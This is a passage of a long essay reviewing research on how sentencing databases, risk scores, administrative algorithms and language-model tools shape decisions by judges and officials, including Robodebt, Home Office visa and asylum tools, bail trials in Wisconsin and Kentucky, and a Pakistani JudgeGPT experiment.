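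In a report published by the Scottish Government, the Sentencing and Penal Policy Commission said that nobody can quickly follow a person or case through the whole justice system, and that linking the records takes slow manual work. Researchers working for a public body now cannot make comparisons that High Court judges once had quick access to.

### Why judges withheld authority

Doob argues that the Canadian systems failed because judges saw no need for information that carried no authority. They weren't used to numerical information, and their legal tradition gave no weight to other trial judges' current sentencing practices. Guidance on sentencing came from the Court of Appeal. A judge who passed an unusually long sentence had to worry about what that court would say, whereas the database could show her only that her colleagues were more lenient.

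This explanation fits Saskatchewan, where the appeal court backed the system and judges made some use of it. It fits Scotland less well, where the senior judges who could have supplied the authority had wanted the system and shaped its categories. If the system lacked only authority, the Court of Criminal Appeal could have told judges to consult it.

Tata (2000) tries to explain this reluctance in *Resolute Ambivalence*. He argues that judges have to justify sentences in two ways that are in tension, by saying that they treat like cases alike and that they do justice to each individual. To keep both justifications available, they need a system that they own but do not officially endorse.

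Suppose a man gets eight years for an offence that usually leads to five or six. If the appeal court had endorsed the database, his lawyer could cite the usual range against the judge, who would find it harder to rely on the special features of the case. If judges had rejected the database, they would find it harder to persuade a minister that they cared about consistency. While it stays optional, they can mention it to the minister and set it aside in the man's case. Tata sees this as more than hypocrisy, because people expect judges both to be consistent and to respond to the special features of each case.

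A harsher explanation is that judges are hiding the incoherence of their sentencing. The Scottish judges' refusal to let outsiders see the data gives this some support, especially as they kept calling the system a pilot after it was fully working. But inviting university researchers to compile 15 years of their sentences would have been a strange risk for judges with something to hide. This explanation and Tata's could also both be true, since a judge may sincerely believe that both justifications matter and still be relieved that nobody can check how she chooses between them.

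Tata's explanation doesn't account well for the timing. Judges presumably needed both justifications just as much when they commissioned the database as when they let it decay. According to Gormley and colleagues, the senior judge in charge had changed, and so had the apparent threat from politicians. This suggests a more ordinary explanation, that judges lost interest because the database had been useful as a defence against guidelines and the danger seemed to be over. Tata's explanation also fits poorly with Saskatchewan, where an appeal court did back a system. His argument explains why judges might like a system to be optional better than it predicts what will happen to that system.

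### Acceptance, use and influence

Scottish judges accepted a system that they owned, that made no recommendations and that they were free to ignore, but this freedom also made it easy to neglect. Gormley and colleagues conclude that voluntary use was both the system's main appeal to judges and its main weakness. They also conclude that such information is unlikely to make sentencing more consistent without formal authority.

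Besides authority, Scotland's system lacked a permanent organisation to maintain it. The New South Wales system was also designed to leave judges' discretion alone, but it had such an organisation, with staff whose job was to maintain the system. Having these staff may matter more to a system's survival than ordering judges to consult it, but the two effects are hard to separate with so few systems to compare and so many other differences between the courts.

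A permanent organisation doesn't guarantee a supply of data either. The Sentencing Council for England and Wales, a statutory body, asked Crown Court judges to fill in a form about each sentence from 2011 to 2015. They completed about 60% of the forms, and the council ended the survey partly because judges found it onerous. The judges were doing extra work for a database that mainly served other people. The Scottish clerks were in a similar position, since their typing would benefit the judges there.

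The US Sentencing Commission has more recently released a tool that shows judges average sentences for a given guideline, offence level and criminal history. It has the support of an established organisation and, unlike the Scottish system, works alongside official guidelines. Even so, Gormley and colleagues say only that it may reduce unjustified variation if judges consult it.

A judge might also consult a system every day and still pass the sentences she would have passed without it. Researchers could investigate this by asking judges to write down the sentence they have in mind before they open the database, then comparing it with the one they pass. A judge who was thinking of six years for a robbery, and then saw a usual range of four to seven, would probably still choose six. Cases in which the judge had ten years in mind would reveal more. If she came down to seven, the researchers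 would need to ask whether she had noticed something about the robbery that she'd missed, or just didn't want to stand out.

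## How does a system shape a decision before anyone formally decides?

Decision-makers usually cannot choose whether to use software that handled a case before they saw it, whereas Scottish judges could leave their sentencing database closed. In the case of the disability claimant who missed two medical appointments because she was in hospital, the claim form may have a field for missed appointments but none for the reason. The program may count two missed appointments as a failure to cooperate and put her file in a queue where officials spend a few minutes on each case. The official may then see a refusal already drafted, a button marked "approve" and a summary that omits the hospital letter. The official can still grant the claim, but little on the screen would give them a reason to.

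This example combines steps that agencies and courts have usually automated separately. At each step, people who never meet the claimant can decide something that the official later treats as given.

### Which facts have a field

Rothschild-Elyassi's *The Datafication of Law* (2022) traces how turning federal sentences into data changed American judges' work from the mid-1980s. Congress set up the US Sentencing Commission in 1984 to write guidelines. Its members could not agree on a philosophy of punishment, so they based the guidelines on average past sentences. They had computer records of almost 100,000 convictions and gathered fuller files for 10,500 of them. Staff coded the offence and certain aggravating and mitigating circumstances, then estimated how much prison time each accounted for.

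The resulting sentencing grid largely excluded age, education, employment and family responsibilities. Judge Roger Miner protested in 1992 that these were "the very elements that enable judges to tailor individual sentences".

Rothschild-Elyassi argues that the method also carried old discrimination forward. If courts had punished black defendants more harshly for an offence, the average for that offence would include the extra time, and nothing in the grid would show where it came from. The commission then used the same categories to assess new sentences. In a random sample of 2,258 cases, it classed 82.3% as "compliant" because they fell within the calculated range. A judge's reasons for going outside the range did not affect the classification.

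The guidelines were binding at first, so early compliance is weak evidence of how much the data influenced judges. In 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory, yet most sentences stayed within them. Other researchers attribute this to habits local courts had formed. Rothschild-Elyassi adds the pressure of being measured, and cites emails in which judges urged colleagues to stay within the range to avoid visible disparities and a harsh reaction from Congress. The emails support this explanation for the judges who wrote them, though those judges feared Congress, which could act on the data.

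### How law becomes code

Before software can apply a statute, someone has to decide what its words mean and turn them into instructions. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, explains why this matters, drawing on student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. In a street-level bureaucracy, the kind Lipsky studied, an official meets the applicant and decides. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official types the facts into a computer that guides or makes much of the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff design the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

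Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion moves from front-line officials to system designers, legal policy staff and IT specialists. An official might once have considered whether a particular student really lived away from home, but the designers now set one definition of living away from home for every student. This can protect students from an official's prejudice or bad mood, but nobody considers an unusual case unless the designers foresaw it. Bovens and Zouridis were writing about large agencies that make routine decisions in bulk, and did not extend the argument to police officers or teachers.

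McCann (2023) similarly argues in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* that in Canada, the people who design and buy algorithms fix an interpretation of the law without seeing how it affects applicants. McCann has no objection to automation where the law leaves nothing to interpret, as in British Columbia's lottery for moose-hunting permits.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much can depend on one line of a calculation. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 the government compared the earnings that people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If someone did not explain a mismatch, the system spread the annual figure evenly, often over the whole year:

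assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Her annual income was A$26,000, which the formula spreads evenly as A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which she earned nothing. The system would flag her as having unreported income and owing money.

Compliance officers had used averaging before, but they had often also asked employers for payslips. The scheme cut out most of that work and left people to find the payslips themselves, sometimes years later. In Amato v Commonwealth (2019), the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt based on averaging was invalid because the averaged figures could not show that Amato owed it. When Justice Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he put the total at about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts asserted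 against about 433,000 people.

Robodebt fits Bovens and Zouridis's argument in that one choice about what counted as proof replaced thousands of separate inquiries. An officer with the woman's payslips could have seen the mistake in a minute. But senior officials and ministers, more than programmers, made that choice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. Officials and ministers went ahead because the proposal promised large savings. Discretion had moved up the hierarchy as well as across to the designers.

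### Which queue the case joins

In 2015 the British Home Office began using a "streaming tool" for visa applications. The software used a series of yes/no questions to rate each application green, amber or red for risk. An official then decided whether to issue the visa.

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, an official watchdog, examined the tool in 2017. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* reports that managers in Croydon expected each official to decide 75 green, 35 amber or 25 red visit applications a day, which allowed roughly six minutes for a green application and 17 for a red one. When someone temporarily deleted a single question, the tool rated some normally green applications amber, which meant extra checks.

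In early 2017, officials in Croydon issued visas to 96.4% of visit visa applicants rated green, 81.1% of those rated amber and 48.6% of those rated red. A tool that predicted applicants' prospects well would produce a similar gap even if its ratings influenced no one, so these figures don't show that the colours swayed officials. Officials also departed from the rating over 3,600 times in two months, in about 3,100 cases by giving a visa to an applicant rated red. Among people applying to settle in Britain, applicants rated red succeeded more often than those rated amber, by 72.2% to 62.5%.

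The arrangements around the tool provide better evidence of influence. Managers had to review decisions that departed from the colour, but decisions that followed it received only general quality checks. Croydon had five managers to do both. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the colour to justify those decisions. In 13 cases, the official's note was the same standard paragraph, which included the words "Streamed Green" and nothing about the applicant. Officials had guidance to keep no documents when they issued a visa to an applicant rated green, so anyone who wanted to correct the tool might find little evidence of a mistaken green rating.

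In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool in court because it used applicants' nationality. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), published by the council's barristers, sets out their argument that applicants from a "suspect" country were more likely to be refused, and that officials then used the high refusal rate to justify keeping the country on the suspect list. The Home Office suspended the tool that August, so no court ruled on the argument. The department rejected Foxglove's description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people" (BBC, 2020).

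The replacement sorted cases by complexity instead of risk. At first, staff checked four things by hand: recent travel to certain countries, the cost of the trip relative to income, two years of employment, and a stay of under a month. Applicants who met at least three went to a junior official and the rest to a more senior one. The department later automated part of this and brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, found that officials generally decided cases on their merits and considered the evidence soundly. But complex cases took longer, so the sorting still affected how long an applicant waited, as well as who read the file.

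A newer Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), can determine whether an official looks at a case at all. It searches the records of people subject to immigration control. The Home Office told the data protection regulator that each "business rule" includes or excludes certain conditions and then recommends an action for staff to consider next (ICO, 2024). The tool was meant to spare staff from searching for cases. The ICO upheld the department's refusal to disclose some details of the rules, on the grounds that disclosure could harm immigration control.

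The government says a human official reviews every recommendation, according to Eastern Eye (2024). Even if this is true, the official reviews only the people the rules picked out. Someone with an equally strong reason to be left alone, or to be removed, may never be reviewed. Even an official who considers each recommendation carefully has no way to notice that most of them concern people from one group.

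### What the summary leaves out

An asylum interview can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more. The Home Office has tested a language model that summarises the transcript for the official who decides the claim. In its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with a summary spent 23 fewer minutes (32% less time) reviewing a transcript than a comparison group did.

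The evaluation found no difference in the quality of decisions, but the pilot didn't test what happens when a summary is wrong. Specialists checked every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the officials never had to catch those errors. Catching them would have been hard because the summaries had no references to the transcript. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said their absence limited the time they saved.

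None of the 11 officials the evaluators interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decision or could do so. Earlier research on judges suggests treating such answers with caution, and an official can't easily notice the effect of information missing from a summary. Of the 26 people who answered the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information.

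A summary can also mislead when every sentence in it is defensible. Suppose an applicant says soldiers arrested her "in March, I think, or after the rains", and the summary gives the date as March. If another document gives May, the official may see a contradiction, though the applicant was only unsure. Carrie Villiers's social worker similarly turned a denial into "no recollection", but the social worker had been in the room, knew what she was changing and left a hint for the defence lawyer. A model's summary will contain no such hint unless its designers make it show its sources or indicate uncertainty.

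The minister Alex Norris told Parliament that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim, and called it "an aid to case working" (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). EIN, an immigration law network, reports the opinion of lawyers instructed by the campaigners Open Rights Group. They say that this tool and a second one, which searches and summarises information about countries, "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of merely organising the sources. Both statements can be true, because the official decides the claim but may be reading the model's version of the applicant's story when doing so.

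The summary's influence depends largely on whether the official also reads the transcript. The Home Office says that the summary replaces no stage of the process, but given the 32% time saving, officials may be finding the same passages faster or reading fewer of them. It's impossible to tell which from the evaluation, because officials logged their own times. Applicants are poorly placed to find out, because nobody tells them when officials have used the tools in their case, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*.

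### What the draft already says

American judges have long signed opinions that their law clerks drafted. In 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after staff had used language models to help prepare them.

Judge Julien Neals issued his opinion in June, in a securities case against CorMedix. The company's lawyers reported errors three weeks later. According to Grassley (2025), the senator who questioned both judges, the lawyers complained that the opinion contained statements the defendants denied making, quotations that did not appear in the cited cases, and wrong outcomes for some of those cases. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers reported the errors. Neals (2025) explained in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. He called the release of the opinion "human error".

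Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order in a civil rights case in Mississippi. Its errors included naming people who were not parties and misquoting state law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate at first called the mistakes "clerical". He later said that a clerk had used the program Perplexity to synthesise information from the court's file, and that an early draft had gone out without the usual review, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

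The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges signed the final rulings. In Baum and Laux's terms, each signature was a gate, because there would have been no ruling without it, but neither gate stopped the mistakes that opposing lawyers later found. Neals was right that people had failed to check the text, and checking could have caught these errors, since anyone can look up a quotation. A draft that quotes real cases accurately but leaves out the best argument for the losing side would pass the same check. The judge might read that draft carefully, agree with it, and never consider the missing argument.

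Two withdrawn rulings can't show how often this happens, or whether either judge would have ruled differently with a better draft. The errors in both came to light because a party had lawyers with time to check the court's work. A benefits claimant who receives a fluent refusal letter is less likely to check the citations. Neals has since banned the tools from research and drafting in his chambers, while other judges and law professors argue for more use of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). A ban would prevent AI-invented quotations, but a clerk's draft, like an AI's, can leave out one side's best argument.

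### Which option is the default

A difference in paperwork can act as a default. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) draws on documents the Home Office disclosed about IPIC. According to the group, officials have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, and they have longer to change their minds after a rejection than after an acceptance. An official who is unsure therefore saves time by accepting, but then has less time to correct a mistake.

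Privacy International also describes a tool for the quarterly reviews of migrants who wear GPS ankle tags. It typically recommends keeping the tag or switching to a device the person carries, and reviewers can accept or reject the recommendation. An automatic "harm score" sets the minimum time before the switch. On this account, reviewers don't have the option of ending monitoring altogether, even if they think it is right.

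The group campaigns against these tools and complained to the regulator about them in August 2025. The documents describe how the tools are meant to work, but not how often officials accept their recommendations. There is a reasonable case for asking officials to explain why they depart from a recommendation, because it discourages arbitrary decisions. The same argument applies when they accept a recommendation to detain someone.

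The form that American judges complete after each federal sentence sets a similar default. It follows the order of the guidelines. The judge reports the calculated range, states whether the sentence falls within it and, if not, has to tick one of the listed categories. She can add an explanation in her own words, but Rothschild-Elyassi notes that the data will still record a departure of a certain type. A research centre at Syracuse University publishes federal judges' average sentences by name, so a judge who often departs can expect others to notice.

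### What officials do with the categories

Officials can influence these earlier steps because they often decide what goes into the system. By the end of 1989, some 200 federal judges had declared the sentencing guidelines unconstitutional and 120 had upheld them. After the Supreme Court upheld the guidelines, many judges resisted more quietly. Rothschild-Elyassi describes them manipulating the numbers while appearing to comply. For example, a judge who thought a range too harsh could find that the offence involved a smaller quantity of drugs. One judge complained in an anonymous survey that the guidelines had made "charlatans and dissemblers of us all". Courts in different districts also developed their own customs, and sentences below the range became more common through the 1990s.

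Visa officials had a similar power over labels. In Croydon, marking an application "complex" removed it from the figures on whether the office was meeting its deadlines. ICIBI examined 88 applications that staff had put in one such category in one month, and judged that 33 did not belong there. Some were waiting for documents that another office had failed to send. Staff's discretion over the label protected the office's statistics more than the applicants. Neal later found staff relying on shared notes about extra checks that nobody had formally approved.

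These examples count against the idea that software simply takes discretion away from front-line decision-makers. McCann argues that discretion never lies in an algorithm itself, only in the people and organisation around it. Bovens and Zouridis's description therefore fits Robodebt, where no official interpreted the incoming tax data, much better than it fits a federal court or the Croydon visa office.

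But choosing what to enter is worse than deciding openly. The judge who finds a smaller quantity of drugs may reach a fair sentence, but the commission's data will then record a small offence and a sentence that followed the guidelines. Researchers who use the data to revise the guidelines will not know that she thought the range too harsh. A defendant before a stricter judge will not benefit from her view, because she never stated it as a reason that his lawyer could cite.

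This kind of discretion also requires an official to know which facts the system leaves out. The federal judges knew that a defendant had children or a job, and resented being unable to take it into account. A benefits official who reads a summary that omits the hospital letter doesn't know there is anything to reclassify. She may have full authority to grant the claim, plenty of time and no inclination to defer to the computer, and still refuse it because, as far as she can tell, the claimant didn't turn up.

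## What do judges and officials do with algorithmic advice?

Some people fear that decision-makers will defer to advisory software. Psychologists use the term automation bias for following a machine's advice when other available information should have prevailed. There is also the opposite fear, that decision-makers will ignore the advice and courts will buy software that changes nothing. Researchers can test both fears most directly where a judge receives a recommendation and is free to reject it.

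Most of this research is American and concerns older statistical risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review it in *Man and Machine* and conclude that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found only one machine-learning tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, although Durham's HART was another.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score three risks: missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash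 bail.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They worked out the algorithm's recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in only about half of them, chosen at random. They could therefore see how often the judge would have agreed with the recommendation without seeing it.

| | Judge not shown the PSA | Judge shown the PSA |
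|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

When the judge had not seen the PSA's recommendation, the judge's decision still agreed with it in 69.9% of cases, so most of the agreement had nothing to do with the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give this figure, rounded to 70%, as the rate at which judges who saw the PSA followed it. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10). It hardly changed how often the judge set cash bail, though it somewhat changed who had to pay it.

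It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court after an unconditional release. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by comparing the two groups. Because chance decided which cases came with advice, both groups should contain about the same proportion of people who would behave well if released. That unknown proportion cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other:

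change in error rate = (m₁ − b₁) − (m₀ − b₀)

Here m is the share of all arrestees who got a signature bond and then misbehaved, and b is the share who got one and behaved. The subscript 1 means with advice and 0 means without.

Suppose that without advice a judge releases 70 people out of 100, of whom 10 miss court and 60 attend. With advice, the judge again releases 70 out of 100, but 8 miss court and 62 attend, so there are two fewer mistaken releases. Since both groups of 100 include the same number of people who would attend if released, the judge must also have set bail unnecessarily for two fewer people, making four fewer errors per 100 cases.

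The real trial found no significant difference in errors for any of the three risks, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white arrestees. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise, so this is more informative than a null result from a tiny sample. However, they used interim data and present the analysis as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final result. An earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky.

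The design may also have affected how much the judge relied on the PSA. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a model in which judges respond more to recommendations the more often they see them. If this is right, a trial that withholds half the recommendations will understate their effect when every file contains one. The same judge also decided cases with and without advice, and may have learned from the PSA what to look for in the other files, which could blur the comparison.

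### Who gets a departure in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent offenders. For offenders who scored below a cutoff, the guidelines recommended diversion from jail or prison, but the judge made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it, two groups that were much alike apart from the recommendation. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

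The advice therefore influenced judges, but they often rejected it. Fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion received it. The score did not change overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders, because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores, which offset the longer ones they gave to people with high scores. The Dane County judge's decisions shifted in a similar way, but on a smaller scale. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the shift in Virginia reduced reoffending.

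Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* seems to contradict this. It reports on a study, led by Yi-Jen Ho, of over 50,000 Virginia convictions. A recommendation for an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. The two studies' results probably differ because Ho's figures cover people the tool rated low-risk, while Stevenson and Doleac's overall result also includes people who fared worse because their scores were high.

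Virginia's judges tended to be more lenient with young defendants than the tool recommended. Youth raises a person's risk score because young people reoffend more, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points. The judges were not necessarily worse at prediction than the tool, since they may have agreed that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still thought prison was wrong for him.

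Married and employed defendants also tended to receive more lenient departures, while black defendants received harsher ones, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the published version. Ho similarly found that judges refused the tool's recommendations for alternatives to incarceration more often when the defendant was black. Black defendants missed out on probation 6% more often than similar white defendants, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps across the state, but they found a wider gap in the courts that responded most to the score. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

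When judges departed from the advice, they spared young defendants but treated black defendants worse. This makes it hard to call such departures either a safeguard or a problem in general. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of their study, say that the systematic departures suggest judges had objectives other than those built into the tool.

Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take to suggest that judges did not find them useful. Some judges may never have understood the scores well. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges said they were "very familiar" with the tool, and 22% said they were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

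### Advice as political cover

Virginia used a different score for sex offenders. It could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range for people with high scores, so legislators had no reason to expect it to lower sentences. Offenders just above the cutoff received sentences about 34% longer than those just below. Yet incarceration rates and sentence lengths for sex offenders as a whole fell after Virginia introduced the score.

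Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the score gave judges political protection. Many judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends can damage a judge more than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. A judge can point to a low score if a lenient decision goes wrong. The researchers call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

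They offer this as one possible explanation and did not test it directly. It fits Tata's account of judges as people who must justify sentences to several audiences. It would also mean that a score can affect a decision without changing the judge's view of the offender. For example, a judge who already thought a man was harmless may feel safe enough to say so when the score supports that view.

### Kentucky's default

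Kentucky put more pressure on judges to follow the advice. A 2011 law required them to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for people rated low or moderate risk. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the default.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the law considerably changed the kind of bail judges set but increased releases only slightly. Even this effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges were more likely to override the default for moderate-risk black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same rating.

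In *The Roadblock to Reform*, a brief about Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) warn that the effects of risk scores depend crucially on how judges use them. In a later paper, they argue that a score is unlikely to bring about reform unless judges face some meaningful penalty for departing from its recommendations. Kentucky required judges to give a reason when they departed, which was evidently too weak a penalty to change their habits for long. A stronger penalty might have kept more people out of jail, but it would also have made it harder for judges to act on something the score had missed.

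### Laboratory experiments and pooled results

In laboratory experiments, researchers can show the same case to many people with and without advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss two such experiments from 2019. In one, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. This figure understates how far people accepted the advice, because anyone who already agreed with the algorithm had no reason to change their prediction.

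Green and Chen found that participants who received algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but considerably less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms about both black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race. The participants in these experiments were members of the public making predictions, who had no caseload, could not be overturned on appeal and did not face a young defendant in person.

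Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies of places that adopted risk tools and found lower incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). The reduction in incarceration is fairly large, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small. With an odds ratio of 0.63, a court that would otherwise lock up 40 people out of 100 would lock up about 30.

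Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the underlying studies to be at serious risk of bias, and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. A county that buys a risk tool may also hire more pretrial staff or elect a reforming prosecutor in the same year, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effects from those of the other changes. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles on race and ethnicity and found little evidence that the tools had unequal effects, but they also reported a lack of good studies. Their review therefore gives only weak reassurance, particularly as Albright and Ho both found unequal departures when they examined how judges responded to a particular recommendation.

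### What staff do when nobody is measuring

Researchers who spend time in courts and parole offices can see how the scores used in statistical studies were produced. CASTAC's *Rule of Law by Machine?*, an essay on an anthropology blog, describes a parole office where the author was an intern in the mid-1990s. Staff had to rate each person leaving prison from 1 to 3 for both risk and needs, and the two digits were supposed to guide the parole plan. Another intern, who was training the author, said that "everyone's a 2-2", as he had been taught by whoever trained him. The agents despised the tool and preferred their own intuition.

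A researcher with only that office's records would have found a completed assessment in every file. She might have concluded that the parolees were very similar, or that agents followed the tool closely, when the agents had actually stopped using it to distinguish between parolees.

Angèle Christin found subtler forms of resistance in *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), which draws on fieldwork in American criminal courts and online newsrooms. Legal professionals ignored risk scores or put off using them, manipulated the information they entered to get the scores they wanted, and openly criticised the tools' methods. Managers often described the technology as far more important than it was in daily work. Some federal judges had similarly manipulated the figures behind the sentencing grid.

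For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk tool for sentencing, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Pruss attributes this to local customs about pre-sentence reports, changes that the state's sentencing commission had made to the tool after years of opposition, and poor communication with judges, rather than to a general distrust of algorithms. Some judges therefore neglect the advice before they have formed any opinion of it. For example, a judge in a county that rarely orders pre-sentence reports may seldom see the tool's output.

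These accounts cover few places, and people who agree to talk about a tool may be the ones who dislike it most. They are still better than sentencing data at explaining why a tool has no effect, because unchanged sentences could mean either that judges considered the score and disagreed with it or that they never opened it.

### Officials and stereotypes

Research on officials outside courts has looked more directly at when people accept advice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. They told some participants that a prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any of the experiments.

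The second experiment, with 904 participants, also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype and discount it when it doesn't. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm, so the software did not create the tendency.

The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may wear off as the scandal recedes. Alternatively, civil servants may be less prone to selective adherence than the public, or better at hiding it from researchers.

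The comparison with a human expert is a demanding test of automation bias because it can detect only extra deference to a machine. An official who approves whatever the fraud department sends may accept an algorithm's output just as uncritically, and the test would miss this.

### Deference and neglect

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think that the high rate of overrides and the score's fading influence in Virginia should calm fears of automation bias. The record does rule out wholesale deference by the judges studied. The Dane County judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations, and Virginia's judges refused most of the diversions the tool suggested.

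But automation bias concerns cases where other information should have prevailed, and an average is weak evidence about those cases. Seeing the PSA moved the judge's decision towards it in a net 5.6% of cases. The judge may have overlooked a long record of missed court dates each time until seeing the PSA, or may have given up a sound reason for leniency each time. The agreement rate would be the same either way, so it can't show whether judges depart from advice in the right cases.

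Judges are also unusually well placed to reject algorithmic advice. They have high status, a tradition of independence and, in both Dane County and Virginia, an accepted way of making the decision without the score. Jail officers in Bernalillo County rarely departed from COMPAS. This may be because the recommended security levels were good, but it is still a reason not to assume that jail officers, visa officials or benefits staff will treat advice as judges do.

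Pruss's judges and the parole office came closer to ignoring the advice altogether than decision-makers in the trial or at the Virginia cutoffs, where advice clearly changed some decisions. In most of the larger studies, decision-makers used the advice selectively. They accepted it when it supported something they already wanted to do or could easily defend, and resisted it when it conflicted with their idea of what a person deserved. This helps explain the small overall effects. If a score makes a judge harsher towards some people and more lenient towards others, the average sentence may barely change even though many individual sentences have.

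### Judges with a language model

A risk score helps with only one question, and a judge can usually decide bail without it, but a language model can help with almost every stage of her work, from legal research to drafting the judgment. In a random-sample survey of American federal judges cited in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), more than 60% of the 112 respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 30% had used one for legal research.

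The first large experiment took place in Pakistan, which has heavy backlogs in its trial courts and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and passes the ten best-matching passages to the model. It cites these passages in footnotes that the judge can open, whereas the Home Office's asylum summaries had no such references.

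The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it for judicial work. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT submitted about 212 more prompts each than judges without access, while those given the tool and the general course submitted only about 25 more. As with the Scottish sentencing database, giving judges a tool did not ensure that they would use it.

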